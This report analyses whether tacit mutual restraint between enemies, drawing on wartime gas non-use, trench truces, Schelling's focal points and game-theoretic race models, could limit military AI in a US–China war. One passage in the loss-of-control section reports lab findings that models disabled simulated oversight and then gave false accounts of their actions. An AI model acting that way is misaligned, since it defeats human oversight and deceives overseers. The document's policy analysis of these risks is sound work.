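# Tacit mutual restraint between enemies in war as a model for limits on AI

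## Unspoken limits in war and the AI limits in question

Tacit restraint in war is a limit that each side keeps, without a negotiated agreement, because it expects the other to keep it too. In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asks why nations that are trying to destroy each other cooperate at all, and uses the Second World War as the test. The warring states tried to limit submarine attacks on civilian ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas, but only the limit on gas lasted.

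The main European powers held stocks of poison gas throughout that war but did not use them in combat against one another. A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas, but nobody was prepared to enforce it, and each government expected its enemies to retaliate with gas if it broke the rule. In the Korean War of 1950–53, American and Chinese troops killed each other in large numbers, but the war stayed inside Korea. The United States had atomic bombs and did not use them. American bombers mostly avoided air bases in China, which made those bases a sanctuary, meaning territory that supports the fighting but that the enemy chooses not to attack.

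In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) built a theory of how enemies can settle on such limits without talking. He admitted that the two cases were better evidence than the theory. They show that such restraint can happen, but they fall far short of showing that it usually does.

Could the danger of losing control of artificial intelligence support similar restraint between countries at war? The most important case is a war between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Writers on AI arms control mention tacit restraint, but none seems to have worked out how it would apply in wartime. Applying their arguments to a war is therefore an inference that some of these writers might reject.

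### Treaties, understandings, tacit restraint and plain non-use

A weapon can go unused for several quite different reasons, and from the outside they may look alike.

Some limits are set by treaty. New START limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Its terms were written, public and legally binding.

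Enemies sometimes negotiate an informal understanding without writing it down. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Pawns* describes one between Israel and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah, which ran from July 1993 until April 1996. The United States brokered it as part of a ceasefire, and it was supposed to rule out attacks on civilians, but each side attacked civilians when it judged that the other had broken the terms. Human Rights Watch calls this agreement "tacit", which is a looser use of the word than this report's, since a mediator had negotiated the terms.

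Tacit restraint proper involves no negotiation. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre give the example of anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying during the Cold War without a formal agreement. They also list Germany's withdrawal of its sawback bayonet in the First World War, but that example fits badly because Germany was protecting its own men and did not expect the enemy to give anything up in return. Their longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it.

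Finally, a state may leave a weapon unused because it lacks the means or sees no point in it. China had no atomic bomb until 1964, so the fact that it dropped none in Korea is not evidence of restraint. Bullets that leave glass shards in the body cause extra suffering without doing more to win a battle, so an army that forgoes them gives up very little.

Real cases can fall on both sides of these distinctions, as the restraint on gas does. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 protocol, they declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. Schelling accepts that the wartime agreement had such antecedents but still calls it largely tacit. That seems right. The treaty made the limit clear to everyone, but governments kept to it because they expected the enemy to answer a first use (the first breach of a limit by either side) with gas.

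This is reciprocity, which means keeping a limit only as long as the enemy does. Lamberth and Scharre think it matters far more than legal status, and they point out that gas was already illegal in some forms before the First World War, when armies used it anyway. They rely on a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped states agree on the limits, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and one-sided restraint was rare.

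The word "restraint" has another meaning in current writing about AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use it for a strategy in which the United States would convince its rivals that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gains the ability. The stronger side would make this promise to avert a preventive war. The strategy does not depend on China holding back in the same way, and it would still let the United States build the AI.

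### Limits on use and limits on development

Arms control can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. Some agreements block access to the underlying technology, some forbid making or storing the weapon, some cap its numbers, and some restrict only its use in war. Fujimoto and Benz's definition of military AI arms control covers both development and deployment, but it is better to separate the two when considering wartime limits.

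A limit on use would cover what AI does in the fighting. It might apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, or to AI in military command. The American Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, for example, uses AI to take in and sort information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications.

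A limit on development would cover what a country builds. People worry most about self-improving AI, which does much of the work of building its more capable successors. This work happens far from any battlefield, on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI.

The gas precedent applies only to the first kind of limit. The 1925 protocol banned the use of gas but let governments make and store it, which they did on a large scale. The stockpiles helped the limit hold because a government that feared a gas attack could keep its shells ready, hold its fire, and reply quickly if the enemy went first. A government that wrongly expected the enemy to hold back would have suffered but probably survived.

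Suppose that two countries at war each stop work on self-improving AI, and one of them secretly starts again. When the other finds out, it has nothing ready to respond with. It must begin work that the enemy began months earlier, and if each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next, the gap may widen while it tries to catch up. Patell and Guest take seriously the possibility that a small lead would compound in this way, though they think it far from clear that any lead could become decisive. Even that possibility means a state would have to trust its enemy more to accept a limit on development than to accept a limit on use, and development is also harder to see.

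A wartime limit on development, kept without negotiation, would also have almost no precedent. European powers signed a series of agreements between 1868 and 1936 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, but Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of them tried to stop the spread of the underlying science. The later American–Soviet treaties limited what each side could build, sometimes under complicated rules, but they applied in peacetime.

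However, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to give up weapons that their armed forces do not yet rely on for defence, and they cite the ban on blinding lasers as one that came early enough. By that reasoning, a general might give up an unfinished self-improving system more readily than drones already at the front. I would not put much weight on this, because blinding lasers would not have decided a war.

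The two kinds of limit also overlap in practice. A country that uses its best model to plan military operations can use the same model and chips to write the code for the model's successor.

### Loss of control and who it would hurt

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Official definitions differ slightly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement as one possible source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence for governments, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or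 impossible".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the difference between an extremely costly loss of control and an irreversible one. That difference would matter a great deal to a government at war. Governments at war often accept heavy losses, and a leader who expected to regain control eventually might take the risk. An irreversible loss is different because winning the war would not repair it.

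Loss of control can be deliberate or gradual as well as sudden and accidental. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and cases in which AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence. Gradual loss of control would be a poor basis for wartime restraint, since neither side would see a clear moment to stop.

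According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control over an AI system requires three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining human control. It must tend to use that capability, whether because someone directs it to or because its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. There is some laboratory evidence on the first two conditions. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Experts still disagree widely, with some considering loss of control implausible and others considering human extinction a realistic outcome.

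The condition about opportunity explains much of the danger to the builder. The report breaks opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A military that connects an AI system to its command networks and cloud computing, and authorises it to act quickly, increases all three on its own side. If the system escapes control, the builder's networks are the nearest ones. The enemy also has reason to worry, because a system that can copy itself onto new hardware could spread across borders.

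*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most extreme form of the argument, which concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would overpower any rival's armed forces. But a system that could overpower China's military could presumably overpower America's, so an American government that lost control of it would face the force it had meant for its enemy. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. Their argument also depends on the assumption that AI could be so decisive in war, and anyone who doubts that has less reason to think that losing control of it would be fatal.

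In 1940, governments feared that the enemy would decide to use gas. With loss of control over AI, the harm could come from a country's own system, whatever the enemy decided. That might make restraint sturdier, because each side would have a reason to hold back that did not depend on trust. But restraint is tacit and mutual only when each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. A state that holds back only because it fears its own AI is being prudent, and would do the same if the enemy raced ahead.

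### What war changes

Peacetime proposals for limiting AI mostly assume that governments are talking to each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes such steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they include no means of enforcement or verification. Even this modest channel might not survive the first days of a war. Schelling had the same worry about nuclear war, and thought that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could spoil some of the chances of keeping a war limited.

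Inspections would also stop in wartime. Under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. No country at war would let enemy officials inspect a working missile base, or a data centre that is helping to run the war. Governments are reluctant even in peacetime, because information that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike.

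Meanwhile, a country that slows its AI work in peacetime risks losing markets and influence, but in a war it risks defeat, and safeguards that take time to build start to seem dispensable. CNAS says that arms control is hardest to arrange in exactly the circumstances that call for it most. It adds in the same study that states have sought mutual restraint even at the height of total war, so the difficulty is not always insurmountable.

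### Four views

There are four competing views. On one, which draws on Schelling, enemies can keep a limit without talking if it is a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each side expects the other to settle on it. On another, which extends Katzke and Futerman's argument into wartime, the fear of losing control gives each side its own reason to stop.

Another view is that only a threat would work. Its best-known form is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The remaining view is that a state at war should not limit its AI at all. Its supporters can cite studies of past arms control by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, which CNAS reviews. Both scholars found that effective weapons are hard to regulate, and AI may turn out to be very effective.

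These views differ on facts as much as on values. Schelling's approach requires a line that both governments would recognise and a way for each to detect when the other has crossed it. A threat of sabotage also requires detection, as well as the ability to reach the target. Fear of losing control of AI would restrain leaders in the middle of a war only if they believed in a danger that experts still dispute, and strongly enough to accept a greater risk of losing the war.

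## The view that enemies can keep a limit if the line is plain

Schelling's argument starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. He cannot simply work out where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, and that depends on what she thinks he expects of her. Schelling thought the couple would probably find each other anyway, because each would look for a place so obvious that the other would think of it too.

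He tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people, who could not talk to their partners and won only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Favourite answer | How many chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
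| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York | Grand Central Station | More than half |
| Find each other on a map after a parachute jump | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Random guessing would have produced far fewer matches. Two people drawn at random from the heads-or-tails group would have matched about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. On the grid, blind guessers would match one time in sixteen, while two people from this sample would both have picked the top-left corner about a third of the time, even before counting matches on other squares.

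An answer becomes a focal point because it stands out and there is only one of it. On one version of the map, with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. When the map had several houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

Which choice stands out also depends on who is choosing. The people who chose Grand Central lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and Schelling suspected that this affected their answer. His samples were small and, by his own account, unscientific. Most pairs of enemies have less in common than two residents of New Haven, so his results probably overstate how well the method would work between enemies.

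### Players who want different things

Enemies also have more to disagree about than a couple in a shop. Schelling therefore changed some of the puzzles so that the players still had to match but preferred different answers. In one, heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Most players still chose heads (16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs), although the Bs would have earned more from matching on tails. On those figures a random pair would match about 58% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance and well below the rate when both players wanted the same answer.

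Players did better when the convention was stronger. Three players, labelled A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order, and they won only if all three lists matched. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Of the 16 people who played C, 14 wrote ABC and accepted the smallest prize.

The puzzle closest to war gave each player an army and a map with a river on it. Each player had to choose a line for the troops to occupy, hoping to gain as much land as possible without a clash. Of the 22 people commanding one of the armies, 14 drew their line exactly along the river. Across both armies, the 15 players who chose a line other than the river drew 14 different lines.

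Schelling concluded that when enemies in a limited war reach limits without proper negotiation, those limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He also concluded that the enemies must let the situation determine much of the outcome, even when the only line they can both recognise favours one of them or needlessly inconveniences both.

The rule "no gas" meets the requirement of a difference in kind. A rule allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But each government would have had to guess which rule the enemy had in mind, and a wrong guess at the first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit. The rule's simplicity helped the restraint on gas hold, but so did governments'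 fear of retaliation.

A limit can be plain even if it doesn't mark a physical difference. By the late 1950s engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some people argued that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that this argument was about explosions, while limits in war depend on what each side expects of the other, and that a tradition of not using nuclear weapons had made them different. He suggested a test in which people would separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple limits would match others and that those who chose elaborate ones would match few or none, though he did not think the exercise could prove which limits would last.

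Once one side breaks a limit that rests on expectations, neither can be sure they will find another in time to stop the war from widening. Schelling thought a government might therefore accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break such a limit. He also expected the first use of nuclear weapons to largely destroy the inhibition against using them in later wars, whatever it achieved in the war at hand.

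Governments can make limits easier to find before a war, even without the enemy's cooperation. In another puzzle, each player had to pick one of five letters and knew only their own prizes. One player had proposed the letter R just before the organiser cut off communication. R was chosen by 5 of the 8 players who had proposed it and by 8 of the 9 who had received the proposal, though they had never agreed to it. A government could similarly name a line in peacetime, and its rival would know about the line even if the rival never replied. But a rival may have reason to discourage such talk. If the prospect of an unlimited war deters an attack, making limits easier to find could weaken the deterrent.

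Schelling could use his analysis to see where enemies might find terms if they agreed, but it gave him "no new strong sense of probability" that they would.

### Why a side would keep a limit that it could profit from breaking

In the puzzles, nobody gains by leaving the focal point once the other player has chosen it, but in a war one side often does. An army that uses a forbidden weapon while its enemy is still holding back may win a battle as a result.

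Game theorists represent this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Each side chooses whether to keep the limit or break it, and there are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a side that breaks the limit while the enemy keeps it.
- R, the reward, goes to each side when both keep it.
- P, the punishment, goes to each side when both break it.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a side that keeps the limit while the enemy breaks it.

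The payoffs, from highest to lowest, are T, R, P and S. If the sides choose only once, each does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get P, although both would have preferred R.

A plain line doesn't help enemies who face a prisoner's dilemma only once. The economist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that a focal point works by drawing both players to one of several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. A prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, in which both sides break the limit, so there is nothing for a focal point to select.

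Repetition changes this, because each side can punish a breach later. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the standard derivation. Suppose that each side keeps the limit until somebody breaks it, and from then on never keeps it again. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. A side that always keeps the limit receives

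R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A side that breaks it now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so restraint can last if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.6, keeping the limit is worth an average of 3 per round and breaking it is worth 2.6. At δ = 0.3, breaking it is worth 3.8 and restraint collapses. If δ is the chance of another round, this condition is not demanding, because at 0.5 the sides expect only two rounds on average, counting the present one.

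Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but not certain. It is still an equilibrium for both sides to break the limit in every round, however much they value the future. But restraint is now one of several equilibria, so a plain line can help the enemies settle on it.

Punishing a breach for ever is also risky, because a side may break a limit by accident or wrongly believe that the enemy has. Tit for tat, which copies the other side's previous move, is more forgiving. The sides can recover from a mistake if the one that made it returns to the limit and accepts one round of punishment without answering it. But if both copy each other strictly, a single mistake sets off reprisals that alternate without end. The milder penalty also deters less, and with the same payoffs and S = 0, it works only if δ is at least two-thirds.

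A known final round causes a different problem. Neither side can punish a breach in that round, so both will break the limit then. That removes the penalty for a breach in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Wars rarely have a known last day, but a government that expects to fall within weeks has little to lose from later retaliation. Myerson describes one way around this, in which the players go on to a different game where friendship is itself an equilibrium. In his example, a player who breaks the limit gains 2 at once but loses 3 later by forfeiting that friendship, so both sides hold back. Relations after a war might similarly deter breaches by governments that expect to survive it.

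### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War often kept such limits. The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used this research to argue that the quiet sectors of the front were repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A battalion of about a thousand men might face the same enemy units for a long time, across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each side would gain by weakening the other before the next big battle, but both preferred quiet to steady losses on both sides.

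The earliest truces may have started at mealtimes, when both sides were fetching their rations. Bad weather also stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes the fighting did not resume when the weather improved. Meals and rain made good focal points because both sides experienced them at the same time. Soldiers arranged other truces by shouting across the lines. Their commanders soon stopped this with courts martial, but had more trouble suppressing truces that needed no words.

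Retaliation kept the truces going. One British officer wrote that his men avoided using rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. German snipers showed what they could do by shooting at the walls of cottages until they had cut a hole. Battalions rotated about every eight days, but the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. Both sides also pretended to their own generals that they were fighting in earnest. In one sector the British fired a gun at the same spot at seven every evening, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

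Raids finally destroyed the system. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to attack the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the men in them. A battalion could not fake a raid, because a real one produced either prisoners or casualties. The British command had begun raiding largely to show the French that it was doing its share, and seems not to have realised that it was also ending the truces.

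Not everyone accepts that this was a prisoner's dilemma. *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), a post on a statistics blog, discusses its author's criticism of Axelrod's book, including the argument that trench warfare did not fit the model. A reader objected that the author had overlooked repetition. But repetition explains the quiet only if soldiers would otherwise have gained by shooting. Axelrod thinks they would, because a weakened enemy is less dangerous in the next battle. Firing may also give away a soldier's position, though, and a soldier who expected to lose by firing had a reason to stay quiet that did not depend on later rounds.

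A bigger difficulty in applying the case to governments is that the generals did not want the truces. Allied commanders believed that equal losses favoured them, because Germany would run out of men first. They ranked mutual killing (P in the model) above mutual quiet (R), so reciprocity gave them no reason for restraint. People in the generals' position would make most of the decisions about AI in a war between the United States and China. The truces show that enemies can set and enforce a limit during fighting without negotiating, but the people who did so were the ones who would otherwise have been shot. Governments can still want a limit on a particular weapon while fighting to win the war, as they did with gas.

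### If one breach could decide the war

The most serious objection to relying on reciprocity for AI is that the repeated game assumes the war continues after a breach. A side that wins the war by breaking a limit will never face the punishment.

In the formula, if R and P stay at 3 and 1 but T rises from 5 to 50, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.96. If the breach ends the war, there are no later rounds in which to punish it. A government then compares the value of victory with the total future value of restraint, which is only 30 at δ = 0.9. CNAS accepts in its study of past arms control that states may abandon a limit to keep "a potentially war-winning weapon".

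Defenders of this view reply that few advantages decide a war at once. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915 hoping for a breakthrough, but the war lasted another three and a half years, and both sides used gas. An enemy that survives the first attack can copy the new weapon or learn to protect itself. Autonomous weapons probably fit this pattern. If one side sent autonomous drones into a sector where both had refrained from using them, it might take some ground, but an enemy with similar drones in reserve could respond with them within days.

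The reply is weaker for self-improving AI, because a secret lead might compound. Leaders act on what they believe about such a lead, whether or not it could win a war. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many armed forces already think of AI as "game-changing", in language that may exaggerate what they are buying. If both governments thought the first breach would decide the war, each would have to suspect the other of planning one. Restraint could then collapse even if both were wrong about the technology.

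### What would make a limit on military AI workable

Lamberth and Scharre apply similar reasoning to AI, although they write about arms control in general, not only war. They ask whether states would want a limit and then whether states could keep it.

Whether states want a limit depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness". A weapon may be horrible because it causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or threatens international stability or the political order. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them because they are so much more useful. But CNAS points out that most states forgo gas, even though the mere threat of it forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

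AI looks unpromising by this standard because it could be useful in almost everything an army does. The risk of losing control of it would be a reason for restraint. That risk fits best in the category of weapons that threaten the political order. Lamberth and Scharre put the crossbow, which popes tried to ban, in this category. Rulers have an obvious interest in controlling anything that might remove them from power.

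Four more conditions determine whether states could keep a limit they wanted. The first is clarity, an argument that comes from Schelling, whose discussion of gas CNAS cites. Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, while complicated rules are more workable in peacetime. "No AI" would not work as a complete ban, because people disagree about what counts as AI and because armies use it for such things as predicting when a vehicle will need repair. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They think limits on particular uses of AI are more realistic, just as those states regulated particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. This creates a tension for tacit restraint, because a narrower limit is easier for a government to accept but is also more like a rule allowing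 "some gas", the kind that has generally survived war less well.

States must also be able to comply, and governments do not fully control their own forces. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, which set off the reprisals that ended restraint over cities. AI could make such accidents more common. An autonomous weapon might cross a line that its commanders meant to respect, and the enemy would have to decide whether to treat the error as a breach. A limit on such weapons would not last long if both sides punished every breach indefinitely.

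Each side must be able to check that the other is complying. This is hard with software, because a missile with an advanced guidance algorithm can look just like one without it.

Finally, a limit is easier to keep when fewer states have to cooperate. This makes AI hard to limit in one respect, because civilian companies develop most of it and many countries can use it. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few can afford. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and finished models can leak. In a war between the United States and China, a limit on training the most advanced systems might depend on only those two governments, while a limit on autonomous weapons would need the cooperation of every ally fighting alongside them.

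## The view that fear of losing control gives each side its own reason to hold back

The restraint on gas depended on each side's ability to retaliate, but a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to stop even when the enemy cannot retaliate.

With gas, the threat of later punishment had to outweigh the temptation to break the limit. With AI, fear of losing control reduces the temptation itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, once T (breaking the limit alone) is worth less than R (both keeping it), a government that expects its enemy to hold back does best by holding back too. This fear would help most where reciprocity is weakest, such as when breaking the limit could win the war and punishment may come too late to deter it. The government building the AI would have to face the danger of losing control before it could benefit from victory.

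The physicist Max Tegmark made a peacetime version of this argument in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024. He wrote that an American race against China for advanced AI would harm American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman model the argument as a game between two states, in effect the United States and China. Each state either races for superintelligence or holds back. They assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, that both governments know this, and that both care most about survival. Each state therefore sees both being at its rival's mercy and human extinction as worst cases.

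Each state's payoffs are as follows:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table supports their argument only when read with the second player's payoff first in each pair, as above.)

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. A state that holds back gets 10 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival races. A state that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. Each state does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate that threshold, but they conclude that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

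The 11% comes entirely from valuing mutual restraint five times as highly as racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify the gap with three dangers: a rival might start a war to stop the project, the builder might lose control of the system, and the few people who commanded it might use it to overthrow democracy at home. They also argue that the conditions that would make racing worthwhile make loss of control more likely. Only very rapid improvement in AI could give a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with slow improvement, and rapid improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the resulting system.

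In their paper, the two states are at peace when they choose whether to race, and a race might cause war. A government already at war would see less harm in racing. Racing could no longer start the war, although it might still turn it nuclear, and leaders who had already taken emergency powers might worry less about concentrating power. Loss of control would then have to account for more of the gap between 10 and 2.

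One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how that fear can fail to restrain a state. In it, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A Chinese system would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which are equally bad for a state concerned only with its survival. The United States therefore races, because building carries a 10% risk and holding back carries a 20% risk. It would hold back only if it became confident enough in Chinese restraint to put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%.

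*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a trust dilemma more gradually. The paper uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and adjusts them in three steps. The last column below shows how sure a state would have to be that its rival would hold back before it made sense for the state to do the same.

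| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Add the benefits of deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the 33% is only a rough guide. But the order changes at the last step, which relies on things such as joint safety research, agreed rules and a lower risk of military conflict. Countries at war would have few of these. Without them the game goes back to the third row, where a government needs complete certainty about its enemy and even then gains nothing by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say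 what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic, though it would be less so in a war.

### The moratorium model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the two states to differ in strength. They call the stronger one the Frontrunner and the weaker one the Laggard. Each chooses once whether to race for superintelligence or to pause. The payoffs are:

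- 1 for a state that wins and keeps control of its system.
- 1 − W for the loser in that case, where W, between 0 and 1, measures the winner's advantage.
- −C for both states if the winner loses control.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when there is less uncertainty (σ) about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

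A state whose rival is pausing should pause as well if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

A state whose rival is racing should still pause if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance of keeping control after racing (0.85), B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

For two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all contest, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is then less sure that a sprint would win.

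When two states are unequal, the weaker one (the Laggard) may race while the stronger one (the Frontrunner) pauses, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It would pause whatever its rival did once C passed about 1.4, but the Laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. The Laggard holds out longer because its best chance of winning is to race while the Frontrunner pauses, whereas the Frontrunner has little need to take risks.

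Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if leaders think losing control would be bad enough, though they accept that competition still dominates. They do not model a war, and hostility enters only through W. War widens the gap between winning and losing, and because C is measured against that gap, the same catastrophe counts for less. Pausing in the model also differs from a wartime halt. When both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence first and takes the winner's advantage, only more safely, which would be little comfort to a government at war if the winner were its enemy.

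### A worked example

The following illustration puts the same reasoning into a war. Its numbers are arbitrary, and only the pattern matters.

- p is the chance that a racing side loses control.
- L = 100 is the resulting loss to both sides.
- G = 10 is the gain from winning the race.
- D = 50 is the cost of defeat.

Suppose first that the enemy is holding back and the war is deadlocked, so that holding back as well preserves a stalemate worth 0. A side that races expects (1 − p)G − pL. This is more than 0 when

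**p < G/(G + L)**,

which is about 9%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same kind of threshold for peacetime. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post adds that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, which is correct as long as a mutual pause leaves both countries where they were.

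In a war, however, holding back may mean defeat. A side that is losing compares the race with −D, so racing pays when

**p < (G + D)/(G + L)**,

which is about 55%.

Now suppose the enemy is already racing and runs the same risk independently. If a side joins and neither loses control, the race is a draw worth 0, so joining is worth −L[1 − (1 − p)²]. Staying out is worth −pL − (1 − p)D, because the enemy either loses control or wins. Joining pays when

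**p < D/L**,

which is 50% here.

In a deadlocked war these payoffs produce the following choices. The last column again shows how sure a government must be that its enemy is holding back.

| Risk (p) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −9.75 | −52.5 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −55 | 97% |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −36 | −60 | 67% |
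| 30% | 0 | −23 | −51 | −65 | 38% |
| 40% | 0 | −34 | −64 | −70 | 15% |

If both sides put the risk of losing control at 5%, they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Between 9% and 50% they face a trust dilemma, and above 50% neither would race whatever the other did. So AI restraint needs less trust than restraint on gas only if leaders believe the danger is large. A government that puts the risk at 10% has its own reason to hold back, but a very weak one, since it would gain 1 point by holding back if the enemy did the same and could lose 36 if the enemy raced.

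The forum post answers a critic, Hunter Ash, who argues that advanced AI cannot be deterred like nuclear weapons. Ash reasons that a state can build a bomb without dropping it, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state without one has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". On the numbers above, that threshold is about right for a side facing defeat but far too high for a side in a stalemate.

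### Why the losing side would break the limit first

When a stalemate turns into a defeat, the highest risk of losing control that the losing government would accept rises from 9% to 55%. It accepts more risk because it has less to lose, even though it is no more confident in its engineers.

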